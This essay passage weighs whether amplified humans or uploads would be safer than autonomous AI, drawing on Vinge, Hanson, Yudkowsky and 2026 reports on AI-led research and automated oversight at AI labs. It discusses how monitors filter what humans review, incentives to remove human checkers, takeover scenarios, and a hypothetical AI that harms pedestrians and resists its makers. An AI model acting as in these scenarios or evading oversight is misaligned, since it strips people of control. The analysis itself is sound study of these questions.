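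If Stock was right, people and machines are parts of the same organism, so there is no separate machine side for people to fear. But being part of an organism would not protect them, since animals shed and replace cells all the time. Stock accepted that *Homo sapiens* would probably disappear and called this a "pseudoextinction", like that of *Homo erectus*, which died out but left descendants. He expected many kinds of human to follow. He also wrote that the organism's long-term direction was largely beyond any individual's control.

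Moravec reviewed Stock's book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended* and agreed with most of it, but he thought Stock greatly overstated the long-term importance of the human form. He argued that automation was already pushing people out of productive work, and that unaltered humans would not remain competitive parts of the organism for long. He also thought it was risky to depend on a single organism, and said he would feel more confident with several spread across the solar system.

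Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, used a *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, to argue to a wider public for altering the brain. He began with the shortness of human life and then turned to the limits of human learning. He cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's review of experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took memory tests. No one retained more than about two bits per second for any extended period. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would yield about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Memorising Shakespeare would take at least four years.

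These figures help explain why Minsky wanted to add capacity to the brain and not only give it faster links to computers. Vinge had estimated that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but if people keep only two of those bits, a faster link alone will not make anyone more learned. Minsky thought capacity might be added with millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves, and that nanotechnology would eventually let people replace every part of the brain. However, Landauer's tests measured what people could later reproduce, and Minsky admitted that the tests did not much resemble real life.

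Minsky did not think it made much sense to talk of "us" and "them". He answered the title's question by saying that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". This makes the replacement of humans sound like one generation following another, but parents usually have some idea of what their children will be like. Minsky recognised part of the difficulty. He asked what such minds should know, how many of them people should make and who should decide their attributes, and said that no existing system of ethics could answer such questions.

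He came closest to a safety argument when he complained that people still could not resolve conflicts between individual goals and global interests. Wiser people might handle dangerous technology better, but he did not apply the point to AI. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were already too long.

### Hanson's uploads

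Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, assumed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that designing intelligence from scratch would prove extremely hard. Computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could write a mind to run on them. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how single cells or other small units of the brain behave, without understanding how the whole brain works. If they could record every unit and connection in one person's brain, they could run the result as a program. Hanson compared this to moving software to a new computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the software works.

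An upload can work, so investors would pay to make one. It can also copy itself, and the copy needs no childhood or training. Hanson gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She would agree to be copied if the copy could repay a loan for its new brain and body and still earn enough to find life worth living. She would keep making copies as long as wages stayed above that level.

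Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers, regardless of how many there are, and 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each. Running an upload costs $10,000 a year, including loan payments. Three lawyers upload themselves, and each will make copies until the wage falls to the lowest he or she will accept.

| Upload | Lowest wage accepted | Number of lawyers when the wage reaches it |
|---|---:|---:|
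| Ann | $60,000 | 1,667 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 3,333 |
| Cara | $12,000 | 8,333 |

Ann stops first, then Ben, but Cara continues until the wage is $12,000. If nobody else will work for that, all 8,333 lawyers are copies of Cara. An upload willing to accept $10,100 would then displace her in the same way, and the wage would end up close to the $10,000 it costs to run a copy.

Cara's copies could avoid some of this by agreeing to limit their numbers and keep the wage just below Ben's $30,000. Hanson acknowledged that families of copies might control their prices this way. Wages therefore fall all the way only if several families are willing to work cheaply and cannot keep an agreement.

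Cara and all her copies still want exactly what she wanted as a human, but a profession that once contained many kinds of people now contains only one. Hanson expected the same selection throughout the economy. The most common uploads would descend from a few people with unusual values, who "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, since they would be the most likely to repay.

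Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour the traits that earned a lineage the most in the long run. Uploads would give up pleasures that did not make them more productive. Most would come to see the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it. Few would raise children, because copying an adult would be cheaper.

Hanson did not present this as a warning, since he expected that the copies would prefer existing to not existing and that total wealth would rise. In his example, clients get more than eight times as much legal work for the same money. Ordinary people could live well if they owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads, and he advised readers to depend less on their future wages and more on assets of this kind. But a displaced lawyer whose only asset was her training would get nothing unless governments taxed the uploads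 and redistributed the money. Hanson recommended such a tax if politicians had to act, but admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains.

He opposed delaying uploading. If it arrived when computers were already very cheap, the first few uploads could fill the world with their copies before anyone else had a chance, so he thought the transition would be slower and fairer if it started earlier. He also argued that a ban in one country would only move the work to another, as Vinge had argued about AI.

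Hanson was least convincing on whether uploads might seize power. He compared them to short people, who could in theory kill all the tall people tonight but have friends among them and no way to organise. Yet he also described families of perhaps a million copies, some of them very loyal, with obvious candidates to represent them. He imagined uploads 7 millimetres tall who lived about 260 times faster than ordinary people, so one of our days would last them more than eight months. He recommended integrating uploads as fully as possible, because violence is more common between groups that live apart, but it is hard to see how ordinary people could stay integrated with neighbours who live at that speed.

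Vinge had hoped that successors who knew where they came from would be less unjust. Hanson's uploads begin with complete human memories and motives, so Cara's copies know their origins. They still produce a world of bare subsistence and disposable lives that, by Hanson's own account, few people today would accept for themselves.

### How common the safety argument was

The table compares the proposals with Vinge's.

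| Author | What changes | Who survives | Reason given | Expected before autonomous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988–89 | The mind moves from the brain to a computer | Uploaded people, whose memories gradually mix | To share in the machines' discoveries | No, a robot performs the operation |
| Moravec, 1994 | Body and brain, up to full conversion into a robot | Near-ordinary people on Earth, converted people in space | Freedom for those who want to exceed human limits | Full conversion: no. Lesser changes: no order given |
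| Stock, 1993 | People and machines form one organism | Many kinds of human descendant | It is already happening and extends people's powers | No order given |
| Minsky, 1994 | The brain gains new parts, then people replace it | Our machine "children" | Long life and wisdom | No order given |
| Hanson, 1994 | Brains become software that can copy itself | Mostly copies of a few people, plus a rich minority | Profit drives it, and total wealth rises | Yes, by assumption |
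| Vinge, 1993 | People gain tools, networks and brain links | People who take part in the change | More options and perhaps more safety, though he withdrew the claim | Probably, because he thought it easier |

These writers knew of Vinge's work. A year after the NASA symposium, Hanson thanked Vinge and Moravec for comments on earlier drafts, but he still gave no safety reason for preferring uploads to AI. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued in a 1994 lecture that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone, but his claim was about performance, not safety.

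The most likely place to find the safety argument is among the Extropians, a mostly American movement that wanted to use technology to overcome biological limits. Their magazine, *Extropy*, began in 1988 with a first issue of 50 copies and, according to *The Extropian Creed*, covered intelligence augmentation from the start. Reboil's *Extropy*, a list of contents for issues 2 to 17, includes articles on smart drugs, memory, uploading and "Technological Self-Transformation". No title describes any of these as a defence against AI. Titles are weak evidence, since Hanson argued against delay in issue 13 under a title that gives no hint of it. But The Observer (1995), which put the movement on its cover, also described people who wanted boundless growth and an escape from biological limits.

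The movement's mailing list, which began in 1991, is harder to judge because, as Muehlhauser explains, subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Messages from 1996 are public, but someone may well have made the argument on the list before then.

In *Transforming Ourselves*, which appeared in November 1996, David Musick expected people to lose control of their machines and saw "self-augmentation" and merging with machines as the only real solution. In his view, people had to become as intelligent as the machines, form alliances with them and make themselves valuable to them. He thought that those who kept up might survive and the rest would not, and he did not claim that amplified people would make the world safer for everyone.

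Lyle Burkhead (1996) replied that greater intelligence did not imply hostility. He said the computer company Sun Microsystems was far more intelligent and powerful than he was, yet he did not feel threatened by it. He added that if machines did declare war, transforming oneself would be "no guarantee of survival". Musick answered that the machines would not need to be hostile, because they would regard humans as a wasteful use of matter and energy and clear them away as builders disturb bacteria in the soil. This answers Burkhead's first point but makes augmentation a weaker defence, because a partly human mind would have to be as efficient as a machine to avoid being cleared away too. Musick seems to have accepted this, having already written that survivors would not even remotely resemble present humans.

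Earlier in 1996, Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber, had compared possible routes in *Paths to the Singularity* and asked which was likeliest. On the list that September, he argued that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively wanted to preserve humanity. He applied this to any superintelligence that could rapidly improve itself, "not just a straight AI", and he expected every early one to have a large computer component.

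Clemmensen argued later that month that a human component would not slow it down. People did not understand human thinking well enough to improve it reliably, but they already knew how to build better hardware and software. A human-computer team would therefore improve its computer half, use the added intelligence to improve that half again, and so on. In October he said that this would start with the first such team. If he was right, a partnership that began as IA would make itself mostly machine, and the person's wishes would count only as long as the computer half continued to follow them.

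## The claim that amplified people could keep up with events and steer them

The closest Vinge came in 1993 to explaining why IA might be safer was a parenthetical remark that it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance". A fuller version of the argument is that people who grow more capable as technology advances stay involved in what happens. They would understand each new step well enough to notice when something has gone wrong and correct it before the next.

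This argument goes from taking part in events to understanding them, and from understanding them to controlling them, but neither step necessarily follows. A clerk in a large bank can take part in its business without understanding its finances, and a customer who does understand them may still be unable to change anything.

The argument also applies only to people who keep up with each stage of amplification. If people amplify themselves in ten stages, those at each stage may understand the next one. But someone who stopped at the first stage cannot check what the people at the tenth say about their work, and has to trust them.

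### What Vinge claimed between 1993 and 2010

In 1993 Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise most people, perhaps even the researchers who took it. He imagined the researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He did not claim that participants would understand events.

In his talk, Vinge (2005) went further and said that IA might let researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. This might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thoughtful consideration and control. He also hoped that IA and the Internet would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and offer "some safe counsel". He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and that technology could gradually draw on it.

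People can give useful advice only if they can see what is happening. A large public can find mistakes in an open project that its makers have missed, but companies now do much of the most advanced AI research in private. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the independent evaluator METR unusual access to internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders could read METR's main conclusions but could not check most of the evidence behind them.

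In a talk, Vinge (2010) reported that many enthusiasts regarded IA as "a safe and comforting path". They reasoned that people who keep getting smarter might find the Singularity as easy to understand and navigate as earlier technological revolutions. This is the clearest statement of the argument in his writings, but he attributed it to others. He himself thought that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are naturally aggressive, though he added that it could come gradually.

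In 2010 he himself claimed only that people and their near-term enhancements would be there first, so they could keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them". He made no such claim about later events. He thought that biological life could not keep up in the long run, and that the machine side of a network had much more room to grow than the human side, which would still consist of a few billion people however good the network became. The claim had therefore become more specific since 1993, but it now covered only the start of the transition.

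### Soft and hard takeoff

Whether anyone can keep up depends on how long the transition takes. In 2005 Vinge defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. His 2003 notes had given longer estimates, with decades for a soft takeoff and a few hundred hours for a hard one.

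Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He thought it would begin so abruptly that it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, with early signs like those before an avalanche or earthquake. Besides an arms race, he imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as a marketing success that went further than anyone intended.

A person who sleeps normally is awake for about 67 hours in a 100-hour period. Nobody could design, test and learn to use a new form of amplification in that time, so only people who were already amplified would benefit. Someone IA had made ten times faster would get the equivalent of about six weeks. A mind running a million times faster than a human one, like the prisoner in Vinge's argument against confinement, would get the equivalent of more than 11,000 years.

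A soft takeoff gives people time, but it also weakens the case for IA in particular. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about any soft takeoff, and one of his examples was Moravec's, in which robots do the work. IA would make the most difference in a transition that was too fast for unaided people but slow enough for amplified ones. Vinge did not say how wide that range was, but it would be narrow if machines were improving much faster than people could amplify themselves.

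Vinge listed the advantages of IA under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", but conceded that IA might not slow anything down. In 1998, replying to comments that Hanson had collected on his idea, he wrote that he expected the transition to be extremely fast, although he hoped for a slow one, which "would be ever so much safer". The participation argument works best if the transition is slow, which Vinge did not expect.

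### Who is in charge of a hybrid

Even with enough time, people who join themselves to machines must still make the decisions. In 2010 Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's picture of how this would work. The computer would act as another layer of the brain, adding as much processing power as the user needed. The organic part would want things and set goals, as people have always been good at doing.

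The picture is plausible because people often direct work they could not do themselves. A patient decides whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform it. In his 1998 replies, Vinge had imagined a similar superhuman, whose conscious, deciding part was no deeper than a human being. A far larger organisation below it would process information and pass the results up to the conscious part, which would experience them as extraordinarily good intuition. He pointed out that people already depend on a great deal of mental activity outside their awareness.

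But the deciding part can only choose among the options that reach it. Suppose a hospital manager wants shorter waiting times, and her machine half examines a million plans and shows her three. She would not know if it had left out a plan she would have preferred. In Ashby's terms, cutting a million plans to three takes about 18 bits of selection, and choosing one of the three takes about 1.6, so the machine does more than nine-tenths of the selecting even though the manager sets the goal and makes the final choice.

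The human half's goals may also change in response to the information she receives, most of which comes from the machine half. One can test her control by giving her a different goal and seeing whether the hybrid acts differently, or by having her object and seeing whether it stops. A hybrid could pass both tests even if she understood very little of what it did, as long as the machine half reported honestly. Her safety would then depend on building a machine that is honest and does what she intends. That is also the main problem with autonomous AI, so Brin's division of labour doesn't avoid it.

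Present-day use fits Brin's picture fairly well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. Outside research on a different sample is less reassuring. More than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

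Machines may also become better at choosing what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that deliberately used 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also told how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the human's. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Where the human's step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test therefore suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but does not show that it is better than researchers' judgement.

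### The bottleneck

A person who stays involved in the work also limits its speed. Suppose a task takes ten hours, with a person working for two and a machine for eight, one after the other. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its eight hours shrink to just under five minutes. The person still needs two hours, so the whole task is finished in about two hours and five minutes, only about 4.8 times as fast as before.

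In general, if people account for a share *h* of the original time and the machine becomes *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

With *h* at 0.2 and *k* at 100, the overall speed-up is 1/0.208, or about 4.8. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up for three values of the human share.

| Human share of the original time | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | Limit, however fast the machine |
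|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

A competitor who also gave the machine the person's two hours of work would finish the task in six minutes, about 21 times sooner. The faster the machine becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person, even as oversight becomes more important.

IA could relieve the bottleneck by speeding up the person too. If better tools made her twice as fast, the whole task would go about nine times faster than at the start. But to match the fully automated competitor, she would have to work 100 times faster. Clemmensen argued in 1996 that people would find it much easier to improve the computer half of a team than the human half. If so, amplification would relieve the bottleneck for a while and then fall behind.

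The calculation assumes that the person and the machine take turns and that the machine would do her part as well as she does. People can often check one piece of work while the machine does the next, which reduces the delay. If the machine is worse at her part, removing her makes the work faster but less reliable. Whether a company would rather wait for her then depends on how much worse the machine is.

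Anthropic has found that human review of its code has already become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. An automated reviewer can work alongside human reviewers, but as it improves, the company has less reason to wait for them.

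### Whether checking is worth the delay

The delay may be worth accepting. In the ten-hour example, keeping the person adds about two hours per task. Suppose one unchecked task in a hundred contains a serious mistake that she would have caught. Checking then saves time overall if such a mistake would take more than about 200 hours to fix. Many mistakes would take less, but one that let a powerful system escape human control might be impossible to fix.

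Setting goals takes even less time, because one decision can direct a lot of machine work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how far they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

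People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This looks like successful steering that took very little human time, but the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people could not have learned that from the score alone. People who only set goals still need to find out whether the machine did what they wanted or merely scored well.

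Oversight can keep pace with the machines if people review very little of their work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic oversees its agents. One automated system screens actions before the agents take them, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions they made in August 2026. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. The arrangement may work well, but it depends on the automated monitors identifying the cases that people most need to see.

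A harder problem is that a company that checks gets only part of the benefit. If it skips a check, it keeps the time it saves, while a loss of control would harm everyone. Each company might be tempted to skip its own checks even if it wanted every company to do them. Vinge had rejected bans for much the same reason.

Some people inside AI companies now want the companies to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models. A company would cross each limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He wrote that developers must not allow this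 without human oversight, because they are unsure whether their methods for making AI behave as intended will work.

Pachocki's proposal would make understanding a condition of going further, which is close to what the participation argument needs. If everyone kept to the limits, it would also remove the advantage of skipping the checks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify, but warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Unless the companies solve this verification problem, the bottleneck will keep giving them a reason to remove people. Solving it would give them much of what they need for the kind of agreement Vinge thought impossible, and IA would no longer be the only protection left.

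### How much people still did in 2026

AI research is the best place to test the claim that people can keep up, because faster progress there speeds up progress everywhere else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of this research AI does. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

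"Leads" here means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. The share of such work had been below 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude assigned the level of automation. The figure therefore depends on Claude's own ratings, but the rise is so large that it would remain even if those ratings were moderately wrong.

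AI-led work could be either IA or close to autonomous AI, depending on what the supervisor does. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explained that the worry behind the measurements is that as AI goes from collaborating to leading, it may start making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, and people may fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are.

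Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often, even on the most complex tasks. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, that people notice fewer of them, or both. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but it describes someone still taking part in work they no longer understand.

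METR's findings are more favourable to the participation argument. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mainly because AI helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. For the moment, then, much of the acceleration came from people working with machines, as supporters of IA had hoped.

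AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress at the time. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The News International uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since people can be involved in nearly every change while AI does a growing share of the work. The 88 per cent figure counts any change that needed human help, so it does not measure how much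 of the thinking people did.

Outside the companies, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. Its programme committee said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. A paper can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, since a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that nobody has understood. But such an author is poorly placed to say what the result means or which question to ask next. The video requirement gives authors a reason to understand the AI's work before they submit, though this slows them down somewhat.

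### Amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, proposed a way to measure whether a machine strengthens people's thinking or replaces it. They compare the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two working as a team. Their amplification index is the team's score minus the better solo score, divided by that solo score. Their dependency ratio is the AI's score divided by the team's, and their measure of human contribution is one minus that ratio. They also retest the person periodically without the AI and record how fast the unaided score rises or falls.

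Suppose a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 80 alone, and together they score 88. The amplification index is 8/80, or 10 per cent, and the dependency ratio is 0.91, which Di Santi and Florida treat as a sign that the AI dominates. If the person scores only 50 without help a year later, the arrangement counts as delegation even if the team's score has gone up, so an employer who looked only at the team's results would miss the person's decline.

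Di Santi and Florida tried the measures in a simple computer simulation with three patterns of reliance on AI. In the basic version, no pattern produced a team that beat the better of its two members, even when the simulated people lost no skill. Teams did so only after the researchers added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the joint result. This was almost inevitable, because the basic model gave human skill no way to add to the AI's. The simulation doesn't measure how often real teams beat machines, but it shows that keeping people skilled is not enough to amplify them if the way they work with the machine doesn't use their skill.

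Vinge's claim needs a stricter standard than preserved ability. A person who scores 60 without help every year meets that standard, but if the AI's score goes from 50 to 80 to 99 over the same period, she goes from being able to correct it to mostly having to trust it. To keep up in Vinge's sense, she would need her own understanding to grow roughly as fast as the AI improves. Tests with the AI switched off could show whether it does, but Anthropic's automation figures and Google DeepMind's 88 per cent measure only how people and AI divide the work.

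## The claim that human motives are a safeguard

A second reason for thinking IA safer than autonomous AI is that the most amplified people might still want roughly what everyone else wants, even if nobody could check what they were doing. An amplified person starts with human values and a lifetime of memories. Because a machine starts without these, its makers have to supply its aims and may leave something out.

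Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a plan for building a benevolent machine, gave an example of how that could happen. An AI runs a city's traffic. Its makers have told it that congestion is bad and that people should arrive on time, but not why either matters. It might run over pedestrians to keep traffic moving, without any hostility towards them, because nobody had given it a reason to count that as bad. The makers could add a rule about pedestrians, but they would then need rules for cyclists, ambulances and anything else they had overlooked. Yudkowsky pointed out that people recognise such outcomes as unfriendly only because they have complex mental machinery for judging them. The makers would have to reproduce that machinery in the AI, whereas an amplified person already has it.

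Vinge made a similar point about ability in 1993. He thought that building up from within ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then building machines "that are all of that". He did not extend the point to values, but it applies to them at least as well, since nobody has a complete description of human values to copy.

The contrast is less sharp than it was, because developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which helps shape the systems' aims. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a web page that favours both amplifying people and shutting down frontier AI development, argues that a large gap in motivation remains even when developers train an AI to sound like us. It calls humans "pre-aligned" on the grounds that the cleverest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. There are many very clever people to judge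 this by, but none is far beyond the human range of intelligence.

In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors, and any injustice would be "tempered by our knowledge of our roots". This was only a hope, since he had just written that he could not be sure his IA proposals were safer. He wanted unaltered people to be treated kindly, which might include giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Even in this best case, ordinary people might only seem to be in charge, and their welfare would depend on their successors continuing to care about them.

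Knowing one's roots does not guarantee that one will help people still in the same position. A landlord who once rented a cold flat knows what his tenants are complaining about, but he may still not repair the heating if he doesn't want to help them.

### Evolved aggression

Vinge himself objected that human motives might be the problem, because people carry "evolutionary baggage" that makes them treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this baggage might be unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler without it.

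In 2005 Vinge credited the case to his friend Mike Gannis, who thought the baggage might even be suicidal in present circumstances. Gannis joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except the choice of Gannis. The difficulty is that many people would make the same exception for themselves, including some who would be dangerous.

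Yudkowsky explained in more detail why a machine might lack these instincts. Humans evolved to retaliate, so when someone punches a person on the nose, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before the person has had time to think. A young AI might register only that a fist had hit it, and decide not to stand there again. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that the two of them were something like opponents in a game, and that retaliation might change how people behaved in future.

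Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation of selfishness. Natural selection favoured creatures that put themselves first, so people's goals centre on themselves. A designer does not have to remove selfishness from a machine, because a machine will be selfish only if something makes it so. He also thought that humans tend to abuse power because doing so had helped their ancestors, and that it was a mistake to fear the same of minds in general. He therefore saw no good reason why a friendly AI should not acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could. He made this conclusion strictly conditional on power corrupting only humans.

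But a machine can do great harm without any aggression. The traffic controller kills pedestrians without anger or ambition. In Yudkowsky's example, it also needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion, so it could resist its makers if they tried to remove some, even without resenting them or wanting to survive for its own sake.

Evolution also left people with motives that a safe successor would need. Yudkowsky noted that any sufficiently intelligent mind, even an AI that only wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or one that wants to exterminate humanity, will cooperate with others of about its own strength, because they have things it wants and can hurt it. This cooperation doesn't protect people who have become too weak to matter. Human friendship is different, because true friends stay loyal even when they no longer benefit. Amplified people would need such loyalty towards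 the people they had surpassed, and they at least start with some capacity for it.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that IA is safe, since a person with human motives and superhuman power could be terrible. Showing that autonomous AI is safer would also require showing that someone can build the gentle mind and not the traffic controller. Vinge said only that a newly built mind "might possibly" be more benign. Yudkowsky later changed his recommendation. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a defence of human intelligence amplification (HIA) by someone who works on it, he now suggests amplifying people as perhaps the main way to escape catastrophe from AI.

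A gentle machine that obeyed people would also do nothing to reduce human aggression. Its owner would have the same evolved instincts as any amplified person, and the machine would give the owner more power to act on them. Only a machine that could refuse its owner would protect against this, and everyone would then depend on its makers having given it the right values.

### The sinister elite

One of Vinge's reviewers warned that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite," and Vinge adopted the warning in the *Whole Earth Review* version of his essay. He doesn't explain in either version what would make the elite sinister. Its members might start out no worse than other people.

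*HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) gives a fuller explanation. Its writer favours amplification but set out to list every plausible reason it might make an AI disaster more likely, and does not endorse them all. One is that the ways societies keep people decent work best on people of fairly ordinary ability. Parents and teachers pass on values, colleagues notice lies, and courts punish crimes. All of this becomes harder when the person is much cleverer than the parents, colleagues or judges. Very clever people may also have few peers to give them sympathy and support.

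People behave as well as they do partly because of what they want and partly because others are watching. Amplification might leave their motives unchanged but remove that scrutiny, which considerably weakens the argument from human motives.

The first people amplified may also be unrepresentative. If most people disapprove of the technology, those who use it anyway will tend to be reckless or overconfident, and they may become less sociable if others persecute them. A close group of early users might all make the same mistakes and fail to notice. The methods may also raise what intelligence tests measure without adding wisdom, which the writer compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

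In 2005 Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger from amplified people. He was answering Gannis's point about aggression, but his suggestions better suit the problem of an elite. The first was to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work on IA. Public research would not prevent a military elite, but it would make the military less likely to have the only amplified people. The second was to let as many people as possible benefit from IA.

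*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that wide access might help because large majorities usually restrain the few who break moral rules. If only a small group has a powerful technology, rule-breakers may capture it, or the group may start breaking rules because nobody can stop it. If everyone has it, the majority also becomes better at restraining rule-breakers.

Suppose one amplified person in a hundred would seriously misuse the ability. In a group of 50, the chance that at least one member would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, and only the other 49 could match that person. A million amplified people would almost certainly include misusers, about 10,000 on average, but also about 990,000 others of similar ability to oppose them.

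Whether the million are safer than the 50 depends on what one person can do before the others react. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2001 when discussing a future with many independent superintelligences. He wrote that one aggressor is enough to start a war, and that among enough superintelligences there will eventually be one. He thought either attack or defence might have the advantage at the limit of technology. Someone who has gained 30 or 50 IQ points still needs money, equipment and helpers to do much damage, so numbers should usually be a good protection against modestly amplified people, but a poor one against a single mind that could destroy everyone else before they could react.

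*Why would making humans smarter help?* puts more weight on choosing the right people. It says that fear of a power grab is entirely reasonable, but that the problem should be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. These conditions are sensible, but they conflict with Vinge's second remedy, because careful selection produces a small group and gives the selectors a good deal of power. *HIA and X-risk part 2* instead assumes open access, on the grounds that restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, which means that safety can't rely on the users' good character.

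The elite objection also defeats the claim that IA is safe, but it does less to weaken the claim that IA is safer than autonomous AI. A few people who control a very capable and obedient machine are an elite too, and the machine does nothing to improve their motives. The machine does have some advantages, because a court can order its owners to switch it off, and engineers can test it, copy it or restore an earlier version, which no decent society would do to a person. But these advantages last only while the machine is under control, whereas the argument from human motives was meant to offer protection after control was lost.

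### Growing away from the original person

An amplified person's values might not stay human indefinitely. Vinge thought anyone who lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing mentally, because a mind that stayed at the same capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. The enlarged mind would still contain everything the original person was, but only as a very small part, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self.

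This is the problem of value drift, and it can occur without malice or any obvious mistake. If each stage of amplification preserved 95 per cent of what a person cares about, about 60 per cent would be left after ten stages and about 8 per cent after fifty. Real values cannot be measured in percentages, and someone who noticed a loss might try to reverse it. But at each stage the person judges the next one by the values they have by then, so they could approve every step towards a result that would have horrified them at the start.

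A population's values could also drift even if each individual's stayed the same, as in Hanson's argument that competition would favour uploads with unusual values.

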